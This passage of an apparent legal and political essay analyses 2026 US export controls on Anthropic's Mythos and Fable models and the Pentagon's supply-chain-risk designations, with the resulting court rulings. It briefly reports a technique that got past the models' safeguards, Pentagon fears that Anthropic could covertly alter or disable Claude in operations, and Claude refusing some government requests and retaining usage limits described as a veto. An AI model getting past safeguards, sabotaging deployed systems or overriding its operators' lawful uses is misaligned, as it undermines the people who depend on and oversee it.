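Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

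By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, quick warning of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

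### Whether export law covered it

Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, from the export rules issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, concerns foreign military intelligence. The February 2025 version of *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau, which runs export controls, send an "is informed" letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a military-intelligence use in one of about ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or with one of their military-intelligence services. It defines such a use narrowly, roughly as developing, making, operating or maintaining military equipment in support of one of those services.

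Lutnick's order covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce could justify some of that breadth by the risk of diversion, since a ban on Chinese addresses alone would not stop a Chinese military unit from opening an account through a front company in Singapore. That argument is weaker for a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and has already vetted. The Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

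Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, expressly supports letters to single companies. It lets Commerce control emerging technology through interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". But this power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies. Those agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would work, and must give the public a chance to comment.

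Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the order. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process and, if not, what basis it claimed for bypassing it. Commerce could reasonably answer that interim controls exist because the full process is slow, but the text allows them only for technology that the government has identified. Commerce would therefore have to show that an earlier identification covered these models.

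The subsection Lutnick cited also forbids Commerce to control anything that IEEPA protects as "informational materials", a category meant for things like books and films, although the Harvard Law Review treated this protection as a limit that export controls lack. Legion argues that the order violates it, but no settled rule determines whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

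A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Suppose a Brazilian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to correct a computer program. Anthropic's computers run the model and send her the corrected program. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing "technology" or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Releasing object code, the version that machines run, is not a deemed export.

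The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreigner, or a spoken or written exchange that passes it on. The student has seen neither the model's source code nor its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. If she goes home to São Paulo and asks again, only the answer leaves the United States.

The Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology does not release it. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export control.

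Commerce could argue, among other replies, that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and uses them to train its own model. The Harvard Law Review answered that engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code as a deemed export.

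Commerce could also cite a rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) clarified that object code does count when someone hands over "access information", such as a password, that releases software. This weakens the comparison with object code, but the rule probably does not cover Fable 5, because a customer who logs in never receives a copy of the model.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might be technology, and it would reach the person who asked. But this argument supports controlling only dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's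 filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", and the Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". These judgments are closer than they sound. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg reported the letter's wording, and he was comparing the order with the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, which he thought legally dubious. He also doubted that remote use of a model is an export. He noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, because those controls had not traditionally covered it. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, but it does show that there was doubt about whether the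 controls covered remote use.

In Jackson's terms, the order had Congress's full backing if answering a prompt is an export and Commerce had properly identified the technology. If either condition fails, Commerce has no independent power to issue it. The President might claim a direct power over national security, but Congress has set a procedure for controlling emerging technology, and a president who skipped it would be in much the same position as Truman.

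Legion also invokes the major questions doctrine. Rasser overstates the doctrine's role in the tariff ruling by calling it central, since only three justices relied on it. Commerce also has a stronger statutory basis than the President had for tariffs, because IEEPA does not mention tariffs, while the Export Control Reform Act is about export licences. But the Act does not clearly authorize Commerce to license conversations with a computer in Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law against "the mere usage" of AI models. On the public record, the challengers have the stronger argument about ordinary users, while Commerce has a good case for controlling access to the weights. A court may never decide, because Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

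### The order and Fuller's list

An order with a sound statutory basis can still be bad law by Fuller's criteria. The June 2026 order best meets his requirement that laws apply only to future conduct, and least meets his requirement that they be general rules.

Fuller thought a rule with a proper name in it might be unfair but could still be a rule, so he would not have objected just because Lutnick named one company. But generality requires some rule to exist, and it is hard to find one here. Lutnick's letter did not identify a level of capability or risk that Fable 5 had passed, so a rival could not tell from the letter whether its own model would be next. The members of Congress asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all by one standard. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on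 models with comparable capabilities.

Lutnick's letter, unlike the statute and the regulation, was not public. For four days, until Bloomberg's report, customers who lost access because of the order had only Anthropic's description of it.

The order meets Fuller's requirement that laws be prospective. He objected mainly to punishing people for acts that broke no rule at the time, and Lutnick threatened penalties only for access that Anthropic might give after receiving the letter, not for the launch on 9 June. A customer who had built a product on Fable 5 between the launch and the letter may still have felt that the rules had changed without warning.

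The order was clear enough for Anthropic to act on it within hours, but its scope was uncertain. The letter required a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models". If answering a prompt does neither, Anthropic could have kept serving users worldwide and only kept its foreign employees away from the weights. No sensible lawyer would have advised the company to risk prosecution by relying on that reading, so the unclear order had the same effect as a much broader one. No one outside the government knew what would end the restriction either, which is why the members of Congress asked for the criteria.

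The licence requirement narrowly passes Fuller's test of consistency, which concerns rules that make incompatible demands. A company could take part in voluntary testing and also apply for an export licence. But a developer that had relied on the executive order of 2 June had reason to feel misled when the licence requirement came ten days later.

Lutnick's order restricted foreigners' access to the models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so to comply it had to cut off Americans too. Applying for a licence offered little relief, because officials review applications with a presumption of denial under section 744.22.

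The controls were unstable. In May 2025 the administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have put AI model weights on the list of controlled technologies. In June 2026 Lutnick placed full controls on two models, opened one to a list of organisations two weeks later, and dropped the remaining controls four days after that. Every change after 12 June favoured Anthropic, and an official who has made a mistake should correct it quickly. But in his letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed organisation deciding whether to rely on Mythos 5 knew that its access could end whenever he changed his mind.

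The last requirement is that officials apply the rules as written. Section 744.22 allows a letter because of a risk involving military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick's letter identified no military-intelligence use. He may have had classified evidence of one. If he did not, he used a rule about foreign military intelligence to address a general worry about cybercrime, and the order fails this requirement too.

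Despite these faults, the June letter was much better than a telephone call. Lutnick signed it and cited his authority, so members of Congress, a customer and a law review could argue about whether he had that authority.

### Whether technology moves too fast for general rules

The Commerce Department's defenders can point out that legislators cannot write rules for capabilities nobody has seen yet. A dangerous new capability usually appears first in one company's model, so the first order addressing it will name only that company. No agency could have proposed a rule, collected comments and published the result in the three days between the launch of Fable 5 and the order. A detailed public standard might also show attackers where to look.

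These points justify orders against a single company, but a general rule can still govern such orders. American food law, for example, lets the Food and Drug Administration order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious harm, after giving the company a chance to recall it voluntarily. The law sets this standard without naming particular batches in advance. The company that receives an order and its competitors can both compare the order with the law.

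Rasser proposes something similar for AI. An independent agency would check a reported weakness within 72 hours, using tests it had run on the model before release. It could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. A narrow weakness might require a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

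The companies are also trying to write general criteria. Anthropic has proposed scoring a weakness in a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A developer has an interest in a scale that gives its own failures low scores, so a regulator should not adopt this one without changes. But the scale covers weaknesses nobody has discovered yet, contrary to the objection that a general rule cannot.

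A broad standard can leave an official almost as free as no standard. Section 744.22 already uses "unacceptable risk" as its test, and that did not restrain Lutnick much. Rasser's deadlines and written findings would probably restrain officials more than any wording of the standard, because an official would have to reach a finding and publish it within a month. Congress had passed no such law by June 2026. Whether urgent danger excuses acting without one is a separate question.

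### Whether legality asks too little

Joseph Raz accepted most of Fuller's list but thought it had little to do with justice. In *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), he wrote that a legal system built on racial segregation and religious persecution might conform to the rule of law better than any Western democracy. He compared legality to a knife's sharpness, which makes the knife a good one whether it is used to cut bread or to stab someone.

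In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, showed how elected governments can dismantle the checks on their power through properly enacted laws. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed roughly a tenth of them at once and let the government influence who replaced them. The law was public, clear, prospective and possible to obey.

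A bad AI law could be just as orderly. Suppose a legislature required every chatbot with more than a million users to refuse questions about government corruption, and gave a year's notice and a published list of forbidden topics. That law would be far worse than Lutnick's letter, even though it would do better on Fuller's list.

Fuller answered that oppressive governments find legality inconvenient. The Nazis relied on secret laws, and in 1934 they passed a statute that retroactively legalised a series of political murders. His argument has some force, because a government that must announce its rules has to persecute people in the open. But apartheid South Africa carried out much of its oppression through detailed public statutes, so oppressive governments can evidently tolerate the inconvenience.

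Abiri distinguishes two things people want from law, thin legality and thick legality. Thin legality concerns the law's form, and requires officials to make public, stable rules in advance and apply them consistently. Thick legality also requires a political community to make the rules through its own institutions, give reasons people can follow, and let them challenge the result. Fuller's list deals almost entirely with thin legality. Requiring a statute from Congress adds some thick legality, because it concerns who made the rule.

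Thin legality affects what people believe even without thick legality. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that in China legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to the people they surveyed, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. The finding concerns only sociological legitimacy. It gives a government that wants to control AI companies a practical reason to publish its rules, but people assessing that control have reason not to treat publication as strong evidence that it is legitimate.

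An elected parliament passed Orbán's law. One could still use the thick sense of legality to deny that the law was fully legal, but then public authorship is not enough for full legality. The judges needed someone independent to hear their challenge. In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the lower retirement age was unjustified discrimination, but by then other judges already held many of their posts.

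## Proper purpose: when regulating or refusing to buy becomes punishment

Orbán's government had the power to set a retirement age for judges. It said it wanted one retirement age across the public service and more openings for young lawyers. Its critics thought it wanted to choose the replacements. If the critics were right, the fault was in the government's purpose, and nobody could have found it by reading the statute. The requirement of proper purpose addresses this kind of fault, which officials often hide with a pretext, a stated reason that isn't the real one.

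Purpose is hard to prove. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two federal courts examined decisions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made on the same day in March 2026. One found that he was punishing a critic, and the other found that he was protecting the military from an unreliable supplier.

### Arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his kind master never interferes with him. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to watch his moods and stay on his good side. Pettit calls this condition domination, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning at will, without being forced to track the other's interests or answer its objections.

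Interference can also occur without domination. A tax inspector who must apply published rates, and whose decisions a court can reverse, takes people's money without having them at his mercy. By contrast, an AI company on excellent terms with a minister may be dominated without ever receiving an order from him, if its staff check every blog post for anything he might dislike.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that people lose freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to interfere with them. On their view, a master who will almost certainly stay kind takes away less freedom than Pettit thinks. The disagreement matters less for AI companies, because an official who punishes one critic makes other critics more likely to be punished.

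Pettit also worried about private power, and the Pentagon could have used his argument. An army that relies on a model whose maker can interfere with it is, to some degree, at the maker's mercy. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations fits this argument. Its strength depends partly on what Anthropic can do to a model once the army has it.

### How courts test purpose

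The leading English case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board paid them too little. A statute let the minister refer such complaints to a committee of investigation, without saying when he had to. He refused, partly because people would expect him to act if the committee upheld the complaint. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that Parliament had given him this discretion to promote the policy of the statute, and that he could not use it to defeat that policy or to spare himself embarrassment. The committee then investigated and sided with the farmers, but the government declined to act on its report.

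The European Union's courts call the same fault misuse of powers. They annul a measure if objective evidence indicates that an institution adopted it solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it had the power, or to get around a procedure in the treaties. In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), the Council of the EU had held a recruitment competition to appoint one particular official, and the court annulled the appointment. Few claimants succeed, because the institution they are suing usually holds the evidence of its motives.

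In the United States, the Supreme Court's main ruling on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that Ross had the power to add the question and enough evidence to justify it. But five justices rejected the decision because Ross's stated reason was contrived, and courts cannot review an official's reasons if he makes them up. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He expected opponents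 of other decisions to search for signs of insincerity.

These tests can give different results. An official who openly uses a food-safety law to ruin a political opponent fails the English test, even though he offers no pretext. But if he gives a false reason for a step that the law allows, he might pass the English test and still lose in an American court.

### Critics who sell to the government

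American constitutional law has a separate rule for one improper purpose, which is punishing people for what they say. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, set out the rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company has to prove three things:

1. It did something that the First Amendment protects, such as speaking on a public issue.
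2. The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without that motive.

A company has no general right to a government contract, but the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work in retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas, and the commissioners ended his contract after he criticised them at meetings and in the local press. Under the ruling, judges must weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. For instance, a county might be entitled to drop a hauler whose public remarks stopped the rubbish from being collected, but not one whose remarks only annoyed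 the commissioners.

### From contract talks to two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

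In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei told Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

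Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who would make the final decision.

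An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking with another Pentagon supplier. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

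At his meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that if Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 pm on the 27th, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

President Trump announced the government's response on social media at 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", directed his department to make the designation, and announced his ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and the military's suppliers.

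Michael dated his four-page risk memo Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts, and Hegseth made his formal determinations on 3 March, designating Anthropic under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary keep a risky supplier out of national-security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines risk more broadly. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes it as rarely used. Anthropic received notices under both statutes on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

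Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while its other claims belonged in a trial court. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the President's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

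The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon therefore kept one designation in effect throughout, including after Lin's final ruling in August.

### Judge Lin's ruling

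On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and asked what could justify the much broader measures it had taken.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin took this to mean covert attacks, which she thought did not include a company openly insisting on a contract term and offering to leave if the customer dislikes it. The statute also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure would do, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted the finding without discussing any alternatives. A Pentagon regulation assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The government answered that his office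 had taken over this work for AI, and that any errors were harmless.

The bigger problem with the memo was Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's executives testified that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The executives had an obvious interest in the result, but the government had months to rebut their testimony and offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that other suppliers could do the same, and that the only difference was that the government no longer trusted Anthropic.

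She then considered why the government had stopped trusting Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump had both attacked the company's ideology in the posts announcing its punishment. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. She concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, and that this met the test for retaliation.

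She also found signs of pretext. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which made sense only if the military needed Claude, and days later he declared Claude a danger. Michael told Amodei that a deal was close just after calling Anthropic a "hostile" party. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. In the census case the Supreme Court had required officials to give genuine reasons for important decisions, and Lin held that Hegseth had not done so.

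Finally, she found that the designation denied Anthropic due process, because it damaged the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work before the company had any chance to respond. She relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a list of "Chinese military companies".

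One claim that Anthropic lost helps explain what a test of purpose adds. The company argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, and Lin ruled that Anthropic had not proved this. She still held that the agencies that carried out his order had violated the First Amendment. So even if the President had the authority to give such an order, he could not use that authority to punish speech.

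### The government's case

The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's speech played no part in the Pentagon's decision to act against it. They said the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. If Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly, they argued, the Pentagon would have seen the same risk.

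The risk did not depend on bad intentions either. A commander planning an operation needs to know that his software will do a lawful task when he asks. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record described Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with ten minutes to act would see it as giving the company a veto.

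Testing reduces this worry but does not remove it, because testers cannot try every situation that might arise in a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The government also argued that ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach its systems through other companies' products.

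Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

This is a good reason to use another supplier, and probably to keep Claude out of weapons systems altogether, but it doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude as well. The judge also raised a clearer case, asking whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyers would not say yes or no.

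### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or change how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Katsas read "manipulate" more broadly, to include deliberately controlling how a product works. In this sense, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",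 according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that Hegseth had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused his terms, not because it had criticised him. It dismissed the complaint about procedure because, in its view, a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision, so the lack of one was harmless.

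Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. She argued that this statute does not let the Pentagon blacklist a supplier for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lawyers usually read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Sabotage and malicious functions are hostile acts, which favours Henderson. Extracting data need not be hostile, which helps Katsas a little, as does Congress's use of "any person" where the older statute has "adversary". But his reading covers many ordinary products. For example, a company that sells the army a drone with a built-in altitude limit has also deliberately controlled what the drone will do. Katsas could answer that most suppliers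 have nothing to fear, because the Secretary must still find a danger to national security before he excludes anyone. But they would still depend on the Secretary's judgment, and a customer is most likely to call a restriction dangerous when he has just failed to negotiate its removal.

### How both rulings can stand

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
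| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Are open limits on Claude a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused its terms |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Denied due process | Harmless |

The rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. A company can limit how its product works without being an adversary, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The D.C. Circuit also could not overturn Lin's ruling, because it does not hear appeals from San Francisco. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the Associated Press noted that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

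They are much harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel. Lin also had to explain the ban on all commercial dealings and the order to civilian agencies. Hostility explains both well, and neither follows from a disagreement about military contract terms. The exclusion of Claude from defence work can be explained without hostility. But Lin found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory, and it is hard to believe that Hegseth signed that one to punish Anthropic and the other for purely practical reasons.

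His ultimatum of 24 February supports the government's claim that the refusal mattered more than the speech, because he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and the condition he attached was about contract terms. (Lin would point out that the press had been covering the argument since January.) But the ultimatum weakens the claim that he feared sabotage. A company planning to poison its models could sign the contract and do it anyway, so a signature would have been no protection.

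Hegseth may instead have meant the designation mainly to make Anthropic give in. Under *Padfield*, the question would then be whether Congress created this power to help the Pentagon win negotiations. Under section 3252, the answer is clearly no. But Katsas reads section 4713 as treating Anthropic's restrictions as the risk, so an official who uses the power to get them removed can say he is reducing the risk. Katsas's broad reading therefore makes almost any purpose look proper.

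Neither case was over. Lin left the exact terms of her final orders to a separate document and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. An appeal against her March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling, arguing that it conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also quotes Anthropic's complaint that the statute now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

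The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

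### A buyer and a ruler

Like any customer, the government needs to be free to stop buying a product it dislikes if it is to spend public money sensibly. But it can also use its purchases to control what companies do elsewhere. One way to tell the difference is by whether a measure concerns what the government itself receives. If so, it is normally a buyer's decision, but if the measure extends to dealings between other people, the government is trying to rule them and needs legal authority to do so.

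Asking what a private customer could do is a less reliable test. A supermarket chain might well tell a farmer to stop supplying a rival or lose the chain's business, and competition law would only sometimes prevent this. The Pentagon is a much larger customer than any supermarket, and as part of the state it has constitutional duties that no supermarket has.

Ending one contract is the easiest case, because any buyer might drop a supplier over the terms of its product. If the Pentagon wants a model without restrictions and Anthropic won't sell one, they can stop doing business. Both sides accept this, and Lin's orders did not prevent it. But under *Umbehr*, the Pentagon still could not end the contract merely because Amodei had written an essay it disliked.

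Barring contractors from using Claude on defence work is a harder case. A firm that uses Claude to help write targeting software is selling the Pentagon something Claude has shaped. A customer may care what goes into a product, as a hospital does when it refuses bread with nuts in it. The section 4713 designation has roughly this scope, which is the main reason to think it could be legitimate.

The Pentagon did more than set requirements for the products it buys. It publicly gave Anthropic a label that marks a company as a danger to the country, before Anthropic could answer. It could instead have put a clause in its contracts barring suppliers from using any model with usage restrictions, which would have served the stated purpose without singling out a critic. If the Pentagon had a reason to think this would not work, Hegseth should have given it.

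Barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic is the clearest case of ruling. Suppose a company makes boots for the army and uses Claude to answer emails from hikers. Switching to another model would not change the army's boots, but Hegseth's order of 27 February would still forbid the company to use Claude. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that the bootmaker could not safely assume so, since the Pentagon could punish it by quietly giving its next contract to someone else. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen if they kept using Claude.

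Trump's order to the civilian agencies is hard to place on this scale. Each agency was only declining to buy a product, as any buyer may. But the agencies had not each decided that Claude was bad for their work, and some needed time to find a replacement. An order that makes dozens of separate customers leave at once, for a reason unrelated to how any of them used the product, works as a penalty.

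### Whether a bad motive spoils a good decision

Suppose a calm Secretary had studied the same facts, concluded that Claude was too unpredictable for combat, and removed it from every weapons system. Soldiers would be just as safe if an angry Secretary did the same. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the actor's motive. For example, a doctor who detests her patient should still give him the right drug, even though her motive affects what we should think of her.

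American law is consistent with this up to a point. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher who had called a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that the board could win if it would have let him go even without the call. Without that rule, the call would have protected him from losing his job for other reasons, and a contractor at risk of losing its work would have a reason to start a public dispute with the government.

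The government has to prove that it *would* have made the same decision anyway, though, not just that it *could* have. The difference matters most where officials have wide discretion. Almost every driver speeds sometimes. If a police officer tickets only the speeding drivers who have an opposition party's sticker on their cars, he is punishing them for their politics, even though a fair officer could have written each ticket. In Pettit's terms, he dominates them, because whether he fines them depends on what he thinks of their opinions. Scanlon allows exceptions to his view, and public office is a good candidate for one, since officials hold their powers on condition that they use them for certain reasons.

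An official's motive also affects how far their factual claims can be trusted. Courts and voters learn much of what they know about a security threat from the official who wants to act on it, and an official with a grudge is a less reliable source. For example, the central warning in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, had no evidence behind it, and the government dropped the claim once someone checked it.

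A practical objection to testing motives is that it mostly catches indiscreet officials. Hegseth expressed his anger publicly. A more careful Secretary would have kept quiet, waited six weeks and signed a memo about software reliability, and a judge would probably have upheld it. This is a real weakness, but the careful Secretary would also have punished less effectively. An official who wants to make an example of a company needs others to know why it was punished, and other AI companies would not have known for certain what Anthropic had done.

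When a court strikes down a decision for its motive, the public also loses less than it might seem, because an official can usually make the decision again for honest reasons. After the census ruling, the administration could have tried to justify its question properly, and it gave up mainly because the forms had to be printed. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, but it can no longer punish Anthropic as a warning to others.

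The section 4713 designation is the government's best case on this test. Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract terms before Amodei's public refusal, and he might well have kept Claude out of defence work even if Anthropic had refused only in private. It is much harder to believe that he would then also have told a bootmaker which AI model it could use for customer service.

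## Reviewability: what an independent court can examine and undo

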